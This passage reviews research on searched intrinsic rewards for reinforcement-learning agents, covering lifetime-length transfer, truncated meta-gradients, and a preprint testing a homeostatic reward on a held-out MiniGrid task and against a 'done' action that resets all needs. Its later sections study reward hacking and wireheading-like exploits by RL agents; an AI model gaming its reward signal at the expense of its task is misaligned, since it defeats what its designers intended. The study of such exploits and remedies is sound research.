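The box experiment by Singh and colleagues compares lifetimes less cleanly. Two boxes stand in corners of a six-by-six grid. After the agent opens a box, it has one step to eat before the food escapes, and the box closes again with probability 0.1 per step. Singh and colleagues evaluated 54,000 rewards, and the table shows the best one for each combination of lifetime and food supply.

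| State | 10,000 steps, food throughout | 20,000 steps, food in second half |
|---|---|---|
| Just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one box half open, other open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half open, other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one box open, other closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

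Opening a box earned only 0.04 more than the other hungry states in the longer lifetimes, compared with at least 0.11 more in the shorter ones. A small bonus may have been enough because the agent had 10,000 steps to practise before any food appeared. A large bonus could have taught it to hurry from box to box without stopping to eat. Singh and colleagues observed this fault with some rewards, under which agents kept both boxes open more often than they did under the best reward, at the expense of eating.

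Singh and colleagues point out that a shaping bonus would help here only if it lasted long enough to keep the agent opening boxes until the food arrived. But the agent's lifetime and the food supply changed together, so the experiment can't show which of them changed the best reward. Many of the 54,000 candidates may also have scored almost the same, in which case some of the differences in the table are due to chance.

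Two papers that used the same reward allow a cleaner comparison. Singh and colleagues tested their best reward for the bird that cannot see the worm in lifetimes of 10,000 steps, and Sorg and colleagues report results for the same coefficients over 200,000 steps. Neither paper presents this as a transfer test, but their experiments use the same bird and world and differ only in lifetime.

| Reward | Worms in 10,000 steps | Worms in 200,000 steps |
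|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 1.09 | 1.7 |
| None (random movement) | 60.5 | 1,200 |
| Searched reward | 408.7 | 14,900 |

The figures for 200,000 steps are the published rates per step multiplied by the number of steps. The searched reward still worked in a lifetime twenty times as long. Its advantage over random movement grew from about seven times as many worms to about twelve times, presumably because early learning took up a smaller part of the life. With the task reward, the additional 190,000 steps yielded less than one more worm. A bird whose model stays wrong remains stuck however long it lives, so a longer life reduces the need for an intrinsic reward only when the agent is limited by time.

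Nobody repeated the search with lifetimes of 200,000 steps, so it is unknown how much of the attainable gain the searched reward achieved. A bird that tracked which corridors it had already checked ate 0.1153 worms per step, compared with 0.0745 for a bird using the searched reward. Other coefficients might have reduced that difference.

### How far larger tests reached

Alet and colleagues tested their curiosity programs over the widest range of lifetimes, up to 200 times the 2,500 steps used in the search. But the environments also changed, and the reward combiner's schedule was stretched to fit each lifetime, so the tests do not show what happens when a lifetime is longer than planned. If training continued far enough past the planned length, the formula as printed would give curiosity a negative weight, turning it into a penalty.

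The main studies of reward networks, by Zheng and colleagues and Pappalardo and colleagues, used lifetimes of the same length in the search and the test. Pappalardo and colleagues list longer lifetimes as future work.

The reward network from Non-stationary ABC would be interesting to test over longer lifetimes. During the search, each lifetime ended at episode 1,000, just when another exchange of values would have been due, so preparing the agent for that exchange brought no benefit. The network should still prepare the agent if it tracks the time since the latest exchange, but it might not if it tracks the time since the start of the lifetime. Its memory could also drift into values that never occurred during the search, which would make its rewards hard to predict.

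The collapse of the hopper trained with Houthooft and colleagues' evolved loss shows how serious this kind of problem can be. A reward leaves the learner's update rule in place, so it may fail less abruptly than an evolved loss, but the loop example shows that it can still fail.

### What truncated meta-gradients leave out

A search can favour short-term effects even when its lifetimes are long. A reward's parameters $\eta$ influence the policy parameters $\theta_k$ through every earlier update:

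$$\frac{d\theta_k}{d\eta}=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(\frac{\partial\theta_k}{\partial\theta_{k-1}}\cdots\frac{\partial\theta_{j+1}}{\partial\theta_j}\right)\frac{\partial\theta_j}{\partial\eta}.$$

The last factor is the direct effect of the reward on update $j$, and the product in brackets carries that effect through all later updates. Zheng and colleagues divide a lifetime into windows of five updates and drop every term from before the current window.

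Suppose an exploration bonus lowers the return by 0.2 at each of the next ten updates, because the agent wanders, and then raises it by 0.1 at each of the following 90. The total effect is a gain of 7, but a search that measures only the first five updates would find a loss of 1 and reduce the bonus. Averaging over more lifetimes would not help, because it reduces random noise in the gradient but not an error that is the same in every lifetime.

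The lifetime value function corrects part of this bias by estimating the return after the window ends. But the function does not take the agent's weights as input, so the gradient still omits how a lasting change in those weights affects later actions.

The outer discount factor also limits the horizon. Zheng and colleagues set it to 0.99 per step, so task reward that arrives 300 steps later has only about 5 percent of its full weight. In Non-stationary ABC, 300 steps cover at least 30 episodes, which is enough to reward preparation a few episodes before an exchange. In Key-Box, they can cover as few as three of the 5,000 episodes. The search there ran through whole lifetimes, but at each point most of the weight was on task reward from the next few hundred steps.

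Evolution strategies avoid truncation if they score complete lifetimes, but each score then takes much more compute. Shortcuts that save compute can bring back the bias toward quick results. For example, the early stopping that Alet and colleagues used would have removed a program that started well behind the others, even if it would have overtaken them later.

Jackson, Lu and colleagues (2024) studied the same problem for learned objectives in *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. They gave the objective an input for how much of the training time had passed, so that it could change over a lifetime. This improved generalisation to other training lengths. Evolution strategies found objectives that changed a great deal during training, but the usual meta-gradient methods did not. Truncation is a plausible reason, since the benefit of exploring early may come long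 after the truncation window ends.

Intrinsic rewards could use the same information, but the result does not automatically carry over, because a learned objective controls the updates directly. A recurrent reward network can also track elapsed time in its memory, but it cannot infer how much time is left if lifetimes vary in length and its inputs do not indicate the total.

### An experiment on lifetime length alone

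Isolating the effect of lifetime would take little compute in the box world. Its rewards do not depend on elapsed time or total length, so the first 10,000 steps of a long life are equivalent to a complete life of 10,000 steps. An experimenter could run every candidate once for 200,000 steps, with food always available, and record how much the agent had eaten after 10,000, 50,000 and 200,000 steps. The same runs would provide the best reward for each length, the task-only baseline, and each winner's score at the other two lengths. The experimenter would then need to run new lifetimes to score the winners fairly.

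The learner's settings, including the discount factor of 0.99, would have to stay the same throughout, because the best learning rate and exploration rate could change with lifetime length.

Random ABC would be a good domain for testing reward networks. One could search for a reward using lifetimes of 50 episodes, then use it to train new agents for 50, 200 and 1,000 episodes. Repeating the search at the two longer lengths would show how much of the attainable gain the original reward achieved. Running each search with windows of 5 and 20 updates, and again with an evolution strategy that scores whole lifetimes, would help separate two possible causes of failure. If only the rewards from short windows worked poorly in long lifetimes, truncation would be the likely cause. If the evolved rewards failed too, the more likely cause would be that the rewards had adapted to lifetimes of 50 episodes.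 Giving the reward network the elapsed fraction of the lifetime as an input, which Alet's combiner also had, would then show whether this information can prevent that failure.

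## A searched reward on a held-out task and against a new exploit

A reward that worked well during the search can fail when learners get a new action, just as it can when they have a longer lifetime. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, a November 2026 preprint by Chase Metoyer of Northeastern University, tests a searched reward on a held-out task. It then gives new learners an exploit, an extra action that collects the intrinsic reward without any progress on the task.

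According to the preprint's timeline, Metoyer put the search protocol, predictions and statistical tests in a timestamped public commit on 28 October 2026, before any search results existed. The preprint is in its first version, and no independent replication is known.

### A reward made of four needs

The form of the reward comes from biology. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that in homeostatic reinforcement learning, the drive measures how far an organism's internal state is from its optimum, and the reward for an outcome is the fall in that drive. Eating therefore gives a hungry animal a positive reward and an overfed one a negative reward.

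Metoyer gave the agent four artificial needs. One kind of event relieves each need: getting a new view, picking up an object, dropping one, or toggling something such as a door. Every need is a number between 0 and 1 and starts each episode at 0.5. The needs, the drive $V$ and the intrinsic reward follow

$$h_{k,t+1}=\text{clip}\big(h_{k,t}+g_k-s_k e_{k,t},\,0,\,1\big),\qquad V(h)=\sum_k w_k h_k^2,\qquad r_t=V(h_t)-V(h_{t+1}).$$

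$h_{k,t}$ is the level of need $k$ at step $t$, and $e_{k,t}$ is 1 if its event occurs and 0 otherwise. The refill rate $g_k$ is how much the need grows per step, the relief $s_k$ is how much one event reduces it, and the weight $w_k$ is how much it counts in the drive. The clip function keeps needs between 0 and 1, so this agent can't become overfed. A candidate reward is twelve numbers, three for each need.

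The search produced two rewards for the final tests. E is the best that an evolution strategy found, and R is the best that a random search found. The table shows E's weights and reliefs, and the amount each reward gives for the first event of each kind, ignoring any refilling before the event. These amounts follow from the published parameters.

| Event | E's weight | E's relief | First payment, E | First payment, R |
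|---|---|---|---|---|
| New view | 0.554 | 0.928 | 0.139 | 0.092 |
| Pickup | 0.632 | 0.633 | 0.158 | 0.010 |
| Drop | 0.966 | 0.564 | 0.242 | −0.001 |
| Toggle | 0.406 | 0.690 | 0.102 | 0.100 |

For example, E's relief for a pickup is larger than 0.5, so one pickup empties the need. The drive falls by $0.632\times0.5^2=0.158$, and the agent receives that amount as reward. The need never refills under E, so later pickups in the same episode give no reward. The same is true of drops and toggles.

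Only the need for new views refills, and it takes 258 steps to go from empty to full. If the agent goes 50 steps without a new view, this need grows from 0 to about 0.19 and the agent loses 0.021 in reward. The agent regains the 0.021 at the next new view. The refilling need therefore slightly penalizes the agent for staying where there is nothing new to see.

Over an episode of $T$ steps, all the drives in between cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping:

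$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}r_t=V(h_0)-V(h_T)\le V(h_0)=0.25\,(0.554+0.632+0.966+0.406)\approx0.640.$$

E can never pay more than 0.640 in an episode, whatever the agent does. Metoyer proves that the same limit holds for discounted returns.

### The search and its noisy scores

The search used two tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds with seven actions. In DoorKey-8x8, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. Farama Foundation's *Unlock Pickup* describes the other task, UnlockPickup, in which the agent has to unlock a door and then pick up a box in another room. For both tasks, the Farama Foundation lists a task reward of 0 for failure and $1-0.9\,t/T$ for success at step $t$, where $T$ is the time limit.

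Metoyer compared random search with CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that adapts the centre, size and shape of its random variations. Each method tried 120 candidates. Metoyer trained new PPO agents on every candidate, with three seeds per task, which took 1,440 runs. Another 120 runs tested the finalists with fresh seeds, for a total of 1,560.

A run's score was the area under its training curve, calculated as the success rate over the most recent 100 completed episodes, averaged over all of training. Every CMA-ES finalist initially outscored every random-search finalist. On fresh seeds, the CMA-ES finalists' scores fell and the random-search finalists' scores rose, which reversed the order and put R 0.037 ahead of E.

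One would expect this drop from choosing the highest of many noisy scores. In the final evaluation, the standard deviation of E's area between seeds was 0.058 on DoorKey and 0.187 on UnlockPickup. With that much variation, an average over three seeds per task has a standard error of about 0.06. If all 120 candidates in a search had been equally good, the best score would still have been about 0.14 too high. The candidates did differ, so the actual overestimate was probably smaller.

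But selection does not explain why the random-search finalists rose, since they were chosen in the same way. The two groups were given different fresh seeds, and Metoyer suggests that one set may have been harder. The same seed can also give different results on different processors. Neither explanation has been tested, though giving all finalists the same fresh seeds would have ruled out the first.

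Three seeds are few even for choosing among a handful of options. In *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024) ran four algorithms in six small environments, 250 times per hyperparameter setting, then simulated 10,000 papers that used fewer runs. With three runs per setting, the ranking of the algorithms was wrong in 7 percent of the simulated papers on Cartpole and 54 percent on a cliff-walking task. With 30 runs, it was still wrong in 22 percent on Acrobot.

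Part of the difficulty is that many learners either succeed or fail outright. In one example from Patterson and colleagues, about 70 percent of DQN's runs on Cartpole had returns near 20 and the other 30 percent near 250. The average is about 89, but a third of all three-run samples would contain only failures. Patterson and colleagues recommend retesting the chosen setting with many more runs, for instance 100. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, found that how good a setting appears can depend strongly on the tuning seeds, and recommend separate seeds for tuning and testing.

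Metoyer's procedure largely follows this advice. E and R each scored best on fresh seeds among the finalists from their search, and the final evaluation used 20 further seeds per task. Noise in the search scores may have kept a better candidate out of the finalists, but it did not inflate the final results.

On the two training tasks, the final evaluation did not show that E was better than R. Random search may have done well because only a few choices mattered, though this is an explanation after the fact. Metoyer noticed that good candidates tended to have positive weights for pickups and toggles, and no refilling of either need. If each of these four choices has an even chance of being right, one random candidate in sixteen gets all four right, or between seven and eight out of 120. A proper comparison of CMA-ES with random search would need several searches of each kind, because E and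 R each came from a single search.

### Results on the held-out task

The held-out task was KeyCorridorS3R2, in which the agent has to pick up an object behind a locked door, with the key hidden in another room (Farama Foundation, *Key Corridor*). Metoyer chose this task before the search, using a registered rule that also rejected four other MiniGrid tasks. The layout and what the agent has to do changed, while the observations, actions and PPO settings stayed the same.

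New agents trained for 2 million steps with each of five rewards. The novelty bonus rewards views that have been rare in the current episode. The satiation reward, from an earlier paper by Metoyer, is hand-designed and of the same homeostatic type. The table shows the mean area for each reward and, in brackets, how many of the 20 seeds solved the task.

| Reward | KeyCorridorS3R2 (held out) | DoorKey-8x8 | UnlockPickup |
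|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.457 (4) | 0.837 (20) | 0.349 (8) |
| R | 0.298 (0) | 0.867 (20) | 0.294 (3) |
| Novelty bonus | 0.064 (0) | 0.603 (17) | 0.006 (0) |
| Task reward alone | 0.004 (0) | 0.286 (8) | 0.003 (0) |
| Satiation reward | 0.768 (20) | 0.903 (20) | 0.073 (1) |

As Metoyer had predicted, agents trained with E did better on the held-out task than agents trained with R, with the novelty bonus, or with the task reward alone. Every E agent had a larger area than every agent trained with the novelty bonus or the task reward alone. When each E agent was compared with each R agent, the E agent had the larger area in 82 percent of pairs. R gives almost no reward for picking things up, but it still produced about 65 percent of E's gain over the task reward alone.

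#### A large gain with few solved seeds

E raised the mean area from almost zero to 0.457, but only 4 of its 20 seeds solved the task. The mean area can be this high with so few solved runs because it includes partial success. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026), the earlier paper, sets the usual standard for a solved run at an average success rate of at least 90 percent over the last tenth of training. An agent that improves steadily from 0 to 85 percent success over training has an area of about 0.43 but doesn't meet that standard. An agent that fails completely for half of training and then succeeds 95 percent of the time does meet it, with an area of about 0.48.

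E therefore got most agents to succeed some of the time, but few to succeed reliably within 2 million steps. The evidence for reliable success is also weaker. A one-sided test of 4 solved seeds against 0 gives a p-value of 0.053, whereas the differences in area are far too large to be due to chance. Training for another 2 million steps would show whether the other agents were still improving or were stuck.

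#### The comparison with the hand-wired reward

With the satiation reward, all 20 seeds solved the held-out task, with a median of about 630,000 steps to the first solution. If this reward stands in for the best attainable one, E kept about 59 percent of the attainable gain:

$$\frac{0.457-0.004}{0.768-0.004}\approx0.59.$$

The satiation reward is an imperfect reference, though, because it uses information about this task that no candidate in the search could use. On KeyCorridor, its pickup event counts only keys, and its door event counts only the opening of the door that was locked at the start. E's toggle event is the same for every door, and E rewards it only once. The agent may have to open an ordinary door on the way to the key, which uses up that reward before the agent reaches the locked door.

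The satiation reward's need for opening the door also refills, unlike E's need for toggling. Once this need has grown to 1, opening the locked door gives a reward of 1, compared with at most 0.102 from E. Metoyer points out that these two differences occur together, so the comparison can't show which of them matters. The satiation reward also lacks E's need for dropping things, and in the earlier paper it weighted its three needs equally and gave much less relief for a new view.

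On UnlockPickup, where the satiation reward used the same generic kinds of event as E, it reached only 0.073. This fits the idea that the hand-wired events were responsible for its success on KeyCorridor. But UnlockPickup is a different task, and the search had used it to select E.

Four versions of the satiation reward would separate the two causes by combining generic or hand-wired events with a door need that either refills or doesn't. Running each version on KeyCorridor with 20 seeds would take 80 runs and cost little more than a dollar, since the final evaluation and exploit test together took 340 runs and cost about $5 in cloud billing. A new search on KeyCorridor would also have been affordable, since the original search cost about $22. It would show how well a reward based on the four generic events can do there, and therefore how much of that gain E kept.

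#### Why E may have transferred

Metoyer suggests that E suits the short chain of steps with a key and a door that both training tasks share. KeyCorridor has the same chain, with more doors and a hidden key. The four kinds of event in the search were already close to the steps of that chain, so the choice of events probably accounts for part of the result.

Experiments in the earlier paper support this reading. Metoyer found that agents learned DoorKey about equally fast with the satiation reward and with a version whose needs never refilled. When only the need for new views remained, agents did worse than with an ordinary novelty bonus. Most of the benefit had come from the rewards for the key and the door. The search for E produced a similar design, which rewards each kind of step once and gives a small penalty for seeing nothing new.

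E rewards agents for dropping objects, which may explain part of its lead over R. A MiniGrid agent can carry only one object, so in UnlockPickup and KeyCorridor it has to put down the key before it can pick up the target. DoorKey doesn't require a drop, and the Farama Foundation lists the action as unused there. E had a higher average than R on the two tasks that require a drop and a lower one on DoorKey. But among the random-search candidates, those with a positive weight for drops had lower search scores on average, 0.105 compared with 0.171. E also rewards pickups much more than R does, so retraining agents on E with the drop weight set to zero would be a clearer test.

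*Meta-learning adaptive intrinsic reward weighting for curiosity-driven reinforcement learning* (Ziki, 2026) provides some independent evidence beyond this single held-out task. Ziki learned a rule for combining curiosity with task reward on two tasks from a version of MiniGrid, Unlock and Empty-16x16. On DoorKey and UnlockPickUp, agents that used the learned rule finished training with higher task returns than agents with standard curiosity rewards. The experiment transferred a mixing rule rather than an intrinsic reward, but this transfer also succeeded between tasks with similar mechanics.

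### A free action that empties every need

The last of MiniGrid's seven actions, "done", normally does nothing in DoorKey. For the exploit test, Metoyer changed it to reset all four needs to zero. Agents could use it any number of times without penalty. New PPO agents trained with E on DoorKey-8x8, half with the reset and half without. DoorKey was one of the training tasks and E was known to work there, so the effects of the reset could not be confused with those of an unfamiliar task.

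Mean area fell from 0.829 without the reset to 0.136 with it, and the number of solved seeds fell from 20 out of 20 to 4 out of 20. Metoyer had predicted a collapse from the formula before running the test. If the agent presses "done" at the start of an episode, it receives

$$r=V(0.5,0.5,0.5,0.5)-V(0,0,0,0)=0.640-0=0.640.$$

One press gives as much reward as the first new view, pickup, drop and toggle combined. It also removes the incentive to do any of them. When the agent later picks up the key, the pickup need goes from 0 to $\text{clip}(0+0-0.633,\,0,\,1)=0$, so the drive doesn't change and the reward is zero. Dropping and toggling also give no reward for the rest of the episode, because those needs never rise again. Only the small penalty and the offsetting reward for new views remain.

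#### The reset does not make the task worthless

The agents gained very little from the exploit. Their average intrinsic return per episode was 0.637 with the reset and 0.592 without it, a difference of 0.045. An agent that solves the task can collect nearly all the reward available from E anyway, only a few steps later.

Pressing does not prevent the agent from solving the task either. According to Metoyer's earlier paper, the shortest solution in DoorKey takes a median of 17 steps, and the time limit is 640 steps. An agent that presses once and then solves the task in 17 steps gets 0.640 for the press and about 0.82 in discounted task reward, or about 1.46 in total. An agent that never solves the task gets at most 0.640. Giving up on the task therefore earned these agents less of the reward they were trained to maximise.

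The collapse was therefore a failure to learn. At the end of training, agents with the reset available still acted about as randomly as if they were choosing evenly among four or five of the seven actions. Without the reset, the equivalent number was one or two. These numbers of equally likely actions are converted from the policy entropies in the preprint.

The agents did not become fixated on the new action either. They pressed it on 7.9 percent of steps in the last tenth of training, compared with 14.3 percent for an agent that chooses at random. Metoyer had registered the label "wireheading-like" for agents that tamper with their own reward signal, with a threshold of more than one press per episode. The agents easily met this threshold, but a random agent would have too in a long episode, so the fall in area is much better evidence than the label.

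#### How accidental presses could stop learning

A new agent chooses almost at random, so it presses "done" about once every seven steps. Its chance of going ten steps without a press is $(6/7)^{10}$, about 21 percent. In most episodes, it will have emptied its needs before it reaches the key, and picking up the key then earns no reward. Even an agent with no preference for the reset would therefore lose most of E's guidance. The reward of 0.640 for the first press also makes early presses more likely.

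The agents had a mean area of 0.136, compared with 0.286 for agents trained on the task reward alone. The loss of guidance alone should have left the two groups about equal, so the shortfall of 0.150 suggests that something else also hurt the agents. The evidence is not conclusive, because the two groups had different seeds and the results for the task reward alone varied so much that their mean has a standard error of about 0.07.

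The earlier paper has stronger evidence that a reward with a reset can be worse than no intrinsic reward. On DoorKey, agents trained on the task reward alone solved 11 of 20 seeds, while agents with the satiation reward and a reset solved 1 of the same 20. Metoyer found that the reset reduced solved seeds from 71 to 2 out of 80 across four settings. In KeyCorridorS3R1, an easier version of the held-out task, the number fell from 20 out of 20 to 0.

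Metoyer suggests, but has not tested, that frequent small rewards for pressing outweigh the rare reward for reaching the goal. PPO rescales its advantages within each small batch of experience, so a batch full of pressing rewards could leave little weight for the goal. This explanation fits E less well, because a second press under E gives almost no reward, whereas under satiation, needs refill, so every press gives some.

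One could separate the two effects by training agents with E but starting every episode with empty needs and no reset action. These agents would get no reward for the key or the door, and would have no presses to distract them. If their mean area were near 0.29, the additional harm in the original test would have to come from the presses.

### Including exploits in the search

Metoyer concludes that a search can select against only the failures that occur in its environments, and recommends including in them the exploits that designers anticipate. The search for E gives some indirect support for this. If a need refills quickly, an agent can keep collecting reward by picking up and dropping the key. In the earlier paper, Metoyer found this behaviour in 18 of 20 runs on DoorKey when needs refilled fully in 30 steps, and in none when refilling took 160 steps.

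That exploit was available throughout the search for E, but it doesn't work on E because a second pickup or drop in an episode earns no reward. Among the random-search candidates, those whose pickup need never refilled averaged 0.176, compared with 0.107 for the others. Refilling could also lower scores for other reasons, so this doesn't prove that the search selected against the exploit.

A search that included the reset could probably find a reward that discourages it. Here is one such reward, which is not in the preprint. Halve E's weights for new views, pickups and toggles, and give the drop need a weight of −1, with no relief and no refilling. The drop need then stays at 0.5 whatever the agent does, so it has no effect on the other payments. But a reset at the start of an episode now costs the agent 0.051, because it also removes the negative contribution of the drop need:

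$$r=0.25\,(0.277+0.316+0.203-1)-0\approx-0.051.$$

After the agent has satisfied its other needs, a reset lowers its reward by 0.25. Early in training, the agent could still press reset by accident and lose its guidance for the rest of the episode, but it would learn from each press to press less often.

The same reward would fail against a slightly different exploit. An action that raised the drop need from 0.5 to 1 would give the agent a reward of 0.75, more than it gets for a reset under E. The search would not have penalized this weakness unless it had included that action too. The main limit of the remedy is that designers must think of the exploit first. To measure any wider protection, an experimenter would have to search with some exploits and test with others, as with tasks.

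#### More varied tasks

Metoyer also recommends searching on tasks with different structures, such as several doors or distracting objects. This might have fixed E's suspected problem with the first door in KeyCorridor. If the need for toggling refilled, the agent would keep getting rewarded for further doors, but it could also learn to open and close the same door repeatedly. Reducing the relief per toggle would be safer. With a relief of 0.25 and no refilling, the need would take two toggles to empty, and the total reward from toggling would still have a fixed limit.

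In a search with 240 candidates and three seeds, each additional task would add 720 runs, or roughly $10 at the rate of the original search. That is affordable in MiniGrid but would cost far more in environments where a single run takes hours. More varied tasks also wouldn't help with the reset unless at least one contained something like it.

#### Remedies outside the search

Designers can also penalize the exploit directly. With the satiation reward on DoorKey, Metoyer tried several penalties per press. Agents solved 1 of 20 seeds with no penalty, 3 with a penalty of 0.01, and all 20 with a penalty of 0.1 or 1. Metoyer had predicted only 3 solved seeds at 0.1. At that penalty, agents still learned more slowly than they did without a reset action, with a mean area of 0.601 compared with 0.901. Nobody has tried the penalty with E, and it works only if designers already know which action to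 penalize.

Other researchers correct the intrinsic reward so that, like potential-based shaping, it doesn't change which policy is best. *Minding Motivation* (Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a way to keep the benefits of intrinsic rewards while reducing reward hacking, in which an agent pursues the added reward at the expense of the task. One of the paper's examples is an agent that stands next to dangerous objects because they are rare.

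Such a correction would help if the exploit had made it optimal to abandon the task. But in the DoorKey calculation, solving the task already yielded more than twice the reward of pressing "done" without solving it, and PPO still failed to learn. Preserving the optimal policy therefore wouldn't be enough. The rewards would also have to keep guiding an agent that presses "done" by accident early in training, for example by depending on a record of pickups and opened doors that the agent can't erase.
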